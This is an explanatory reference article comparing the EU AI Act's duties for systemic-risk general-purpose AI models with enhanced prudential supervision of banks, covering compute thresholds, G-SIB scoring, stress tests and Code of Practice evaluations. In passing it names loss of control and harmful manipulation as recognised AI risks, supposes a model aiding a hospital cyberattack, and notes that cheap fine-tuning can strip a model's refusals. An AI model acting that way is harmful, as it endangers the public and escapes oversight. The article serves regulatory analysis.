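# EU obligations for systemic-risk AI models compared with enhanced prudential supervision of banks

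## What systemic risk means for banks and for AI models

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The European Union's AI Act classifies some of these models as models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models) because of their capabilities or reach, and it places extra duties on their providers. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

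Banks had a stricter regulatory tier before AI models did. After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers in the United States and Europe imposed tighter financial rules and closer oversight on banks whose failure would harm the wider system. This is usually called enhanced prudential supervision, where "prudential" means that the rules concern a firm's ability to absorb losses and pay what it owes. Lawmakers justified both tiers by systemic risk but meant different things by the term, and the difference affects which tools could work in each.

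### Why banks got a stricter tier

A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and investors. Its capital is the funding it does not have to repay, mainly money from shareholders and profits it has kept. Losses reduce capital first. Regulators call the most dependable kind of capital Common Equity Tier 1, or CET1. If a bank has assets of €100 billion and debts of €95 billion, a loss of €3 billion hurts only its shareholders, but a loss of €6 billion leaves it unable to repay everyone it owes.

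Regulators express capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each asset by a weight for its riskiness and adding up the results. If the invented bank holds €40 billion of government bonds with a weight of zero and €60 billion of company loans with a weight of 100%, its risk-weighted assets are €60 billion. Under a 10% requirement, it must have €6 billion of capital, so it is €1 billion short. Officials also supervise the bank continuously by studying its figures, questioning its managers, and ordering changes when they are not satisfied.

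Before 2008 these rules dealt mostly with the soundness of each bank taken alone. In *Regulating systemic risk*, a 2011 speech, US Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo described four ways in which one firm's distress can damage the rest of the financial system. In the domino effect, a firm fails to pay its counterparties, who then cannot pay theirs. In a fire sale, a firm sells assets in a hurry to raise cash, which pushes prices down and forces other firms that hold the same assets at market value, or have borrowed against them, to sell as well. In contagion, investors see one firm in trouble and conclude that others with similar assets or a similar business must be in trouble too. In the last case, a critical function stops because no other firm has the skill or capacity to take it over from the distressed firm.

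Dominoes and fire sales generally get worse with the size of the firm and the number of its connections, but contagion does not necessarily. Tarullo's examples are the Reserve Primary Fund, whose losses in September 2008 started a run on other money market funds, and Northern Rock, a mid-sized British lender whose collapse drew attention to the whole British mortgage market. Circumstances also matter. The investment bank Drexel Burnham failed in 1990 without causing a systemic problem, while the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008 set off a panic. In a later speech (Federal Reserve, 2016), Tarullo put contagion among holders of similar assets and the withdrawal of short-term funding at the heart of the crisis, with direct links between large firms only part of the problem.

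Other people bear most of these costs. After the crisis, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) reported on the problem to the G20 governments. In *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), they observed that every financial institution has an incentive to manage its own risks and returns, but not necessarily the effect of its risk-taking on the system. Economists call such a cost to others a negative externality. Tarullo concluded in *Regulating Systemically Important Financial Firms* (2011) that a systemically important firm has no incentive to hold enough capital to protect everyone else. The new general standards, Basel III, did not force it to, because regulators had based them on the past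 losses of individual banks.

One way to set the extra capital requirement is to equalize the expected damage (probability multiplied by cost) from the failure of a systemic bank and the failure of a bank just outside the tier. If the systemic bank's failure would cost the financial system five times as much, it should hold enough additional capital to make its failure one-fifth as likely as the other bank's. Tarullo said this method had influenced the Federal Reserve's staff more than any other, but admitted that its results depended heavily on the assumptions.

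The other worry was that governments would rescue large banks. In the autumn of 2008 the US government put billions of dollars of public capital into financial firms, and Tarullo expected officials in any comparable crisis to support rescues again, whatever their principles. Creditors who share that expectation do not charge a large bank for its full risk. The bank can then borrow more cheaply and grow larger, which makes a rescue even more likely. This is the moral hazard that "too big to fail" refers to. Some critics objected that a stricter tier would make it worse, because investors would read a list of systemic firms as a list of firms the state will save. Tarullo replied that investors already expected the state to save these firms, and that higher capital requirements would offset some of the funding advantage. His reply is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on the extra requirement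 being large enough to matter.

### Two definitions

For the IMF, BIS and FSB, systemic risk is the risk of a disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could have serious consequences for the real economy. Both the disruption and the potential for serious consequences are necessary, so a fall in share prices that makes households poorer does not count unless it also interrupts a financial service such as lending. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created the European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk similarly but adds harm to the EU's internal market. Under the regulation, any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree.

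The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official wording. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from a model through the products that other firms build on it to the people who use them.

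The banking definition identifies the system that may break down and the services that would stop. The Act's definition identifies neither, and "society as a whole" is hardly a system in the same sense. The harms the Act covers can occur while the provider is financially sound and the model is working as its designers intended. Both kinds of risk spread, between banks through unpaid debts, falling prices and fear, and along the AI value chain through a model's flaws and abilities.

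*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the Act took the wrong lesson from finance, because it looks at the properties of single models while decades of research on financial crises looked at interactions between firms. The paper gives the example of institutions that all rely on models with similar training data and therefore make the same mistake at the same moment. Something close to this happened in 2008 among firms with similar assets, and it can happen even if none of the models is especially advanced.

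Hacker and colleagues also object to the word "specific". It could exclude any category of harm that older models can also cause, which would leave very little, or it could cover anything an advanced model does, including ordinary text generation. They reluctantly settle on a middle reading, in which a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly greater than less advanced ones do. Under that reading, large-scale discrimination by an older model could do great damage and still fall outside the definition. The criticism of the wording seems right, but it is weaker as a criticism of the tier itself. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain models for practical reasons, such as sparing small firms or concentrating enforcement, provided that the law states those limits separately from the definition of the risk.

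### Two test cases

Suppose a profitable developer with no debts releases a model that helps a criminal group break into hospital networks. This is not a systemic event by the banking definition, because the developer can pay all its creditors and no financial service has stopped. Under the AI Act, however, it is close to the central case of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues report that the Code of Practice singles out four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code is a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers may follow to show that they meet the Act's duties. More capital would have helped the developer pay compensation after the attack, but would not have stopped it. Testing the model for such abilities beforehand, or restricting who could use them, might have prevented it.

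Suppose that a developer is going bankrupt, and that its model is among the most advanced but careful testing has found no serious harm that anyone could do with it. A bank supervisor would want to know who is owed money and who depends on the firm. The extra duties in the AI Act do not mention the provider's finances. But if thousands of businesses have built products on the model and its servers shut down, they lose a function that they may not be able to replace quickly, which is the last of Tarullo's four effects. The Act's definition fits this harm badly, because the harm comes from the model's absence rather than from its capabilities, though a generous reading of "reach" might cover it.

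It is uncertain whether the harmless model belongs in the tier. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that it does. Under that recital, a model with high-impact capabilities should be considered to present systemic risks, and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation is presumed to present them. Hacker and colleagues argue that capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because otherwise a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky just for being advanced. The preamble's wording goes against their reading, but their reading better explains why the Act defines systemic risk separately from capabilities.

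The main danger in banking is that a firm fails, whereas the Act is concerned with the harm a working model does or enables. The two regimes share one economic argument. A developer seldom bears all the losses from an attack its model assists, and a failing bank does not bear the losses from the panic it causes, so neither can be relied on to spend enough on protecting others. The expectation of a public rescue, a major justification for the bank tier, is not part of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

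### What the AI Act requires, and since when

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not the model is in the stricter tier. The European Commission summarises the duties in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers must document certain information about the model and give it to the authorities or to the firms that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

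Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under Article 55, in the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu gives under *Article 55*:

- to evaluate the model with standardised and state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
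- to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties appear to require more than paperwork, since a provider must act to mitigate a risk or secure a data centre. But Article 55 sets no numerical requirement comparable to a bank's capital ratio. It does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, and "adequate" cybersecurity could mean many things. Most of the detail therefore has to come from the Code of Practice or later technical standards, and a provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

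The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, gaining access to a model to evaluate it, requiring measures to reduce risk, imposing fines, and having a model withdrawn from the market. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to an alert of 3 August 2026 from the law firm WSGR. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

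The start of enforcement may not have changed much in practice so far. In an answer on *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says its first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It did so throughout the first year and expects to continue or intensify these talks, using its formal powers only when talks are not enough.

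### Five questions for the comparison

It is fairer to compare the two regimes by how much force their tools have than by which tools they use, because regimes that guard against different dangers will naturally use different tools. The lack of a capital requirement for AI developers, for example, proves little. The following five questions measure that force. They were written for this reference and appear in neither body of law.

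1. Does the tier require conduct the firm would not otherwise choose?
2. Does an outsider verify it?
3. Can the supervisor tighten it for one firm?
4. Does its cost rise with systemic importance?
5. Does failure to comply have consequences?

The first relates to the externality. If a firm would have run the same tests or held the same capital anyway, the rule adds a record of the conduct and perhaps little else. The second matters because outsiders cannot easily see inside either kind of firm. Tarullo blamed the opacity of banks' balance sheets for much of the uncertainty that froze markets in 2008. The third allows for risks that a general rule misses. The IMF, BIS and FSB warned early on that assessing systemic importance would require considerable discretion and that the judgments would change over time.

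The fourth question comes most directly from banking, where US law requires standards to become stricter as a firm's systemic footprint grows. Tarullo defended this on the grounds that systemic importance is a matter of degree and that a rising cost discourages growth that benefits the firm more than the public. The test is harder for the AI Act to meet because its tier attaches to models, not to the size of a balance sheet, so a "no" here should weigh less than a "no" on verification. The fifth question covers both the penalties in the statute and what follows in practice, and the practical record for the AI tier began only in August 2026.

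## How a bank or a model enters the stricter tier

The EU decides which AI models face extra duties mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. International bank regulators score banks each year on 13 measures of their business, and a bank that scores high enough becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and takes on extra duties. The EU also uses a simpler set of tests to decide which banks the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly.

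### The route for AI models

To enter the stricter tier, a model must first be general-purpose. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single arithmetic steps such as multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only forecasts the weather or plays chess is not general-purpose, however much computation its training used. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

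Under Article 51, a general-purpose model enters the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which put it among the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to establish in advance, Article 51 presumes them in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold without a new act of parliament. In its 2024 Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission estimated that training a model above the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models.

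A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, which means the notice can arrive before the model exists. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting the computation used during training and afterwards.

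In its notification to the European Commission, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for evidence such as actual or forecast test results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. On this reading, a model with near-perfect safeguards stays in the tier, although Hacker and colleagues did not want such a model to count as systemically risky. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

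The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. As adopted in 2024, the annex lists the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and test results. It also lists the number of registered end-users and the model's reach, which the Commission must presume to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A small but widely used model can therefore enter the tier, but only if the Commission designates it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider.

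A provider whose model is designated under Annex XIII must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the stricter tier because of its training compute and has since fallen behind the most advanced models. This is odd, because the Commission says that the level of "high-impact" capabilities will rise over time.

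The Commission must ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information.

### Counting compute

For many large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the internal values that a model adjusts as it learns. D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data, counted again each time the model goes through them. Two invented models with 100 billion parameters each show how it works:

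- Model A learns from 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.
- Model B learns from 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × (2.0 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above it.

A provider can instead calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed used. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and, in its example, 50% use. At those rates, 10,000 chips would train Model B in about 28 days.

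As a general rule, providers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, not only the main training run. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If Model A's developer had spent 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on such examples, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would be in the stricter tier.

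Providers may leave out compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments and for generating training data that anyone can access. They may also leave out compute used to train a parent model for distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. This last exclusion seems hard to reconcile with the purpose of the threshold, because a smaller model can acquire much of its parent's ability through distillation.

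The Commission allows estimates of training compute to be off by 30% either way. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train could therefore report 9.5 × 10²⁴ in good faith, which is below the threshold. The margin matters little for a model trained with ten times the threshold amount, but it can determine whether a model near the threshold is reported as above or below it.

### Modified models

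If the original provider continues to train a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and expects the provider to add the new compute to the total. If another company modifies the model, that company normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, which for Model B would be 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, it uses one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold instead. When a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the threshold, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission.

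The European Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the risks of such a large change. In 2025, it acknowledged that few modifications were likely to meet the test and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. The Commission likewise says in its *General FAQ* that companies modifying a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The rule spares small firms a lot of work, but compute is a weak measure of how much a modification changes the risk. A company could use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The underlying test in the guidelines is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission has some room to depart from the one-third figure.

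The rules also appear to leave a gap just below the main threshold. If another company trains Model A further with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵. But the modification uses less than one-third of the original compute, so the company would not normally become the provider, and the original developer did not carry out the extra training. Unless the Commission designates the modified model, it is unclear who would have to notify.

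### The G-SIB score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, designed the score for banks. Its standard, *Global systemically important banks*, measures how much a bank's failure could damage the world economy. It does not measure how likely the failure is, so a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same business get the same score.

The Committee first samples the world's 75 largest banks by total exposures (roughly, everything on which a bank could lose money). It adds the previous year's G-SIBs and any banks that national supervisors put forward under agreed criteria. For each of the 13 indicators, it divides each bank's amount by the sample total and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300 points.

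The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the final score. The table shows the result for an invented bank with exposures of €2,200 billion. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page gives the sample's total exposures at the end of 2024 as €112,282 billion, so the bank's share is 1.96% and its size score is 196. The other four scores are assumptions.

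| Category | Indicators | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Size | Total exposures | 196 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 290 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities outstanding | 210 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting, and trading volume | 150 |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale | 254 |
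| **Overall score** | **Average of the five categories** | **220** |

The cut-off is 130 points. Above it, the Committee sorts banks into buckets 100 points wide, and the capital surcharge rises with each bucket, from 1% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets. With 220 points, the invented bank is in the lowest bucket, which ends at 229.

Ten more points would move the bank up. It could gain them by adding about €12 billion of the hard-to-value assets that accountants call Level 3, because the whole sample held only €756 billion of these. To gain them through size alone, it would need well over €500 billion in additional exposures. The designers meant the score to capture more than size, and this difference shows that it does.

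Substitutability can contribute no more than 500 points to the average. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision introduced this cap after finding in 2013 that the category had a larger effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets. Supervisors can also override the score, for example by adding a bank that falls below the cut-off, but the Committee expects this to be rare and requires documented evidence. A home supervisor must make a stronger case to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it, which is a sensible precaution against national favouritism.

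The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes the results each November. The list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks, the same number as a year earlier (Gandel, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, Reuters, 2026). BNP Paribas moved up one bucket and Japan's MUFG moved down one. The lowest bucket has 16 banks, the next has seven, the third has five and the fourth has only JPMorgan Chase (*Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*, Portfolio, 2026, in Hungarian). Regulators try to keep the fifth bucket empty to deter banks from growing further.

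The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) used data from the end of 2024 for most banks, and any increase in the surcharge takes effect in January 2027. A bank can thus have two years between the date of the figures and the higher requirement. A reduction applies at once unless the national authority delays it.

### Significant institutions in Europe

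Most banks are far too small to be G-SIBs, but some are still large enough to concern European authorities. Under the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the ECB directly supervises "significant" banks in the participating countries, and national authorities supervise the rest. A bank's G-SIB score, by contrast, determines how much extra capital it needs.

Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* gives the main tests. A bank is significant if it meets any one of them:

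- its total assets exceed €30 billion;
- its assets exceed 20% of its country's gross domestic product, unless they are below €5 billion;
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country;
- it has subsidiaries in more than one participating country, and its cross-border assets or liabilities exceed 20% of its total assets or liabilities.

The test based on national output covers banks that are small by European standards but large at home. A bank with €12 billion of assets would meet it in a country with a gross domestic product of €50 billion, but would fall far short of it in Germany. A request for support from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, can also make a bank significant.

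Classification also involves judgement. In a 2018 newsletter, the ECB explained that economic importance includes a bank's connections, how hard it is to replace and its role in a particular sector. The ECB can also take over supervision of a bank that meets none of the criteria if it considers this necessary for consistent standards. A bank leaves the stricter tier only when the ECB issues a reasoned decision under the rules on *Determining the status of a supervised entity as significant or less significant*.

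### Where the designs differ

The AI tier applies to individual models, while the bank tiers apply to firms. For G-SIBs, the Basel Committee assesses the whole group, so a bank cannot lower its score by moving business into a subsidiary. An AI developer could offer five separately trained models, each just below 10²⁵ FLOP, and none would cross the threshold, even if together they served most of the market. Assessing each model separately follows from the Act's focus on what a model can do, but it makes less sense if the concern is how many people and businesses depend on one company.

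Compute is also a less direct measure of potential harm than the bank indicators are. It is an input that regulators use to predict a model's capability and, from that, the harm it could cause. The bank indicators are imperfect too, but they include payments and debts to other banks, which are channels through which a failure would spread. The two tiers do treat precautions similarly. A bank cannot lower its score by lending prudently, and a provider cannot take its model out of the tier by adding safeguards. Both rules seem right, because the tier is meant to ensure that precautions are taken and maintained.

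Banks and AI developers both report their own figures. Banks do so every year on a common template, and the data go through a quality review between June and August. Large banks must also publish their indicators, so investors and competitors can see them. An AI provider, by contrast, chooses its own method of estimating compute and sends the result to the Commission. The Commission can challenge the result, but the guidelines don't provide for yearly collection of comparable figures. This makes an undetected error more likely, particularly for a new developer near the threshold.

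The regimes also differ in their number of steps. Under the Act, models trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP face the same list of duties, although the Commission says the measures should be proportionate to the risks, which might mean more work for the larger model. A G-SIB faces a higher requirement in each successive bucket. The ECB's significance tests are closer to the Act, since a bank is either inside or outside the category. A single step is easier to administer, but the tier then gives developers a reason to keep training compute just below the threshold and no further reason to limit it once they are above.

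### Is compute a good entry test?

The best argument for using compute as the entry test is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, so the Commission can learn about a model before its release. A test based on customers or revenue would usually come too late, because a dangerous capability can do harm in the first days after release. A two-year lag like the one for G-SIB surcharges would be far too long for AI models, since developers may have replaced a model by then.

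Compute is also easy to estimate and fairly hard to dispute. Chips, running times and electricity use leave records, whereas experts can disagree for months about what a test result means. The European Commission makes a similar argument for its lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, because training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number. It also calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it will keep looking for other criteria.

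The main objection is that compute does not measure how widely a model is used or how much people depend on it. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could run in thousands of European hospitals and town halls and still fall outside the presumption, which would cover a model trained with twice as much compute even if it had hardly any users. Annex XIII allows the widely used model to be brought in, but the process is slow and discretionary, and a provider has no duty to notify the Commission when its user numbers grow. Compute is also an unstable measure of capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount.

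The Basel Committee combines the two approaches by using a crude measure, total exposures, to choose most of the banks it will examine, and then using 13 indicators to decide which of them are systemically important. The AI Act uses compute for both steps unless the provider objects or the Commission steps in. In that respect, the 10²⁵ threshold is closer to the ECB's €30 billion test than to the G-SIB score. It is a reasonable way to find models that deserve attention early, but it ranks their importance poorly. Regularly counting each model's business users and the services that rely on it would provide much of the missing information about importance, and Annex XIII already gives the Commission a legal basis for considering reach.

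## Model evaluations and bank stress tests

Large banks and providers of systemic-risk models both have to show what would happen in conditions worse than normal. A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to break them. Public authorities set the tests for banks, whereas AI providers mostly set their own.

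### How the EU tests its banks

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, coordinates a stress test of the largest banks every two years. For the 2025 test, the EBA wrote the method, and the ECB and the European Systemic Risk Board designed the adverse scenario (EBA, 2025). National central banks supplied a baseline scenario, which describes how they expect the economy to develop.

Each bank then used its own models to project its income, losses and capital under both scenarios for the next three years, starting from its accounts at the end of 2024. The rules required it to assume that its balance sheet would not change, so it could not count on selling its riskiest loans halfway through the recession. The EBA also centralised the projection of net interest income, which is what a bank earns on its loans minus what it pays for its funding.

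Supervisors had to challenge banks' projections, because a bank that projects small losses can hope for a lower capital demand. In 2025 the ECB reviewed insufficiently prudent projections more closely and sent staff on short visits to selected banks (ECB, *2025 stress test of euro area banks*, 2025).

In the adverse scenario, geopolitical tensions and inward-looking trade policies pushed up energy prices, broke up supply chains and caused a deep recession. Market interest rates rose, and the prices of property and financial assets fell. The ECB applied this scenario to 96 banks that it supervises directly, which together held 83% of the euro area's banking assets. Of these, 51 took part in the EU-wide test and 45 smaller ones in a parallel, slightly simpler exercise.

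The banks projected losses of €628 billion over three years. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 16.0% of risk-weighted assets to 12.0%, whereas in the baseline it would rise to 17.1%. The fall was smaller than in 2023, mainly because the banks were more profitable and could absorb more of the losses from income. Still, 24 banks would have faced limits on dividends in at least one year, and four would have missed a legally binding capital or leverage requirement.

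The EBA published detailed results for every bank in its sample, which covered 64 banks in 17 countries, some of them outside the euro area. The ECB published less about the 45 smaller banks, giving a range for each bank's lowest CET1 ratio instead of the exact figure, along with some other measures. The Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds euro area banks resilient under adverse stress test scenario* (2025) reported that the Bank of Cyprus was one of these smaller banks.

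The test has no pass mark. Its main consequence is Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital that the ECB expects a bank to hold on top of its binding requirements. The ECB first sorts banks into buckets by the largest fall in their CET1 ratio, and each bucket has a range of possible guidance. The team that supervises the bank then chooses a figure, normally within that range, after considering, for example, whether the bank has sold risky assets since the test. The ranges overlap, so a bank just over the line between two buckets does not necessarily face a jump in guidance.

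After the 2025 test, average guidance fell from 1.3% to 1.1% of risk-weighted assets, according to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), which covers its yearly review of banks. Poor data or weak modelling can also count against a bank in that review and may affect its binding Pillar 2 requirement.

### The US stress capital buffer

The Federal Reserve tests large US banks every year and estimates their losses with its own models. It then turns the result into a binding requirement, the stress capital buffer, with a formula:

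Stress capital buffer = stress capital decline + planned dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher

The Federal Reserve uses "stress capital decline" for the difference between a bank's starting CET1 ratio and its lowest projected ratio in the severe scenario. The second term in the stress capital buffer calculation is four quarters of planned common stock dividends, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets.

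A hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets of $500 billion. Its CET1 ratio falls from 13.0% to 9.8% in the stress test, and it plans to pay $2 billion in dividends.

- Stress capital decline: 13.0% − 9.8% = 3.2%
- Dividends: $2 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.4%
- Stress capital buffer: 3.2% + 0.4% = 3.6%

The general minimum is 4.5%. If the bank also has a G-SIB surcharge of 1.5%, its total CET1 requirement is 9.6%, or $48 billion. If its ratio had fallen by only 1.5 points, the formula would have given 1.9%, so the 2.5% floor would have applied. A bank that falls below its requirement faces limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains.

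The results can change considerably from year to year. The projected fall in the banks' combined CET1 ratio was 2.8 percentage points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2025. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging the results of two consecutive years. If the invented bank's decline had been 2.0% the year before, the average would be 2.6% and its buffer 3.0% instead of 3.6%. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve also proposed disclosing more about its models and scenarios and inviting public comment on them, as described in its *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026).

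The Federal Reserve has suspended the link between test results and capital requirements while it considers these changes. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that existing buffers would stay until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments. All 32 banks in the 2026 test did well, but American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* noted that the results would not change how much capital they had to hold.

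### Evaluations under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has the same legal duty to evaluate but has not committed to the rules below.

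For every systemic-risk model, signatories must assess the four risks the Code names, such as cyber offence and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks of the kinds the Act defines. They must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and run lighter tests during development at points they choose in advance.

The provider also designs the tests. It might give the model virology exam questions, hire people to try to bypass its safeguards, or run a human uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. The Code lists such methods but does not require any of them, although some testing must be open-ended to catch unexpected behaviour.

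The Code is stricter about quality. Results must be accurate in the test setting, hold outside it and be reproducible. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, which developers call elicitation. They must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most tests.

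Elicitation can greatly change an evaluation result. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' methods with the Code, records weapons-related tests in which a model had five attempts at a task. If a model succeeds in 20% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore report 20% and 67% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed five.

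### When outsiders must test the model

The provider must also have external evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The provider chooses the evaluators, but they may not depend on it financially or in any other way, and they need expertise in the risk and adequate security. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse what they type into the model without their permission. These terms are an important part of the Code because limited access has often weakened external evaluations.

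The first of two exemptions is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the provider must have no reason to think that it is materially riskier. The reference model must have either been through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025.

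That second route is lenient because it lets a developer use an older model as the reference even if no outsider ever evaluated it, as long as the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

The other exemption applies when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The exemption makes sense in a field with few specialists, but a provider that wants to avoid outside scrutiny has little reason to search hard, so the AI Office would have to examine how the provider searched. The provider must at least justify its use of either exemption in the Model Report.

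### The Model Report

The Model Report is the document that a signatory gives the AI Office about each model, although closely related models can share one. The European Commission's Code requires it to include:

- a description of the model, its versions and its expected uses;
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
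- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the testers obtained and scored them;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports by external evaluators.

Five samples are too few to confirm a score based on thousands of runs, but they can reveal a badly designed question or a model that refused the task.

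The provider must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The Code has no approval step, so a provider may release a model on the day it hands over the report, before anyone at the AI Office has read it.

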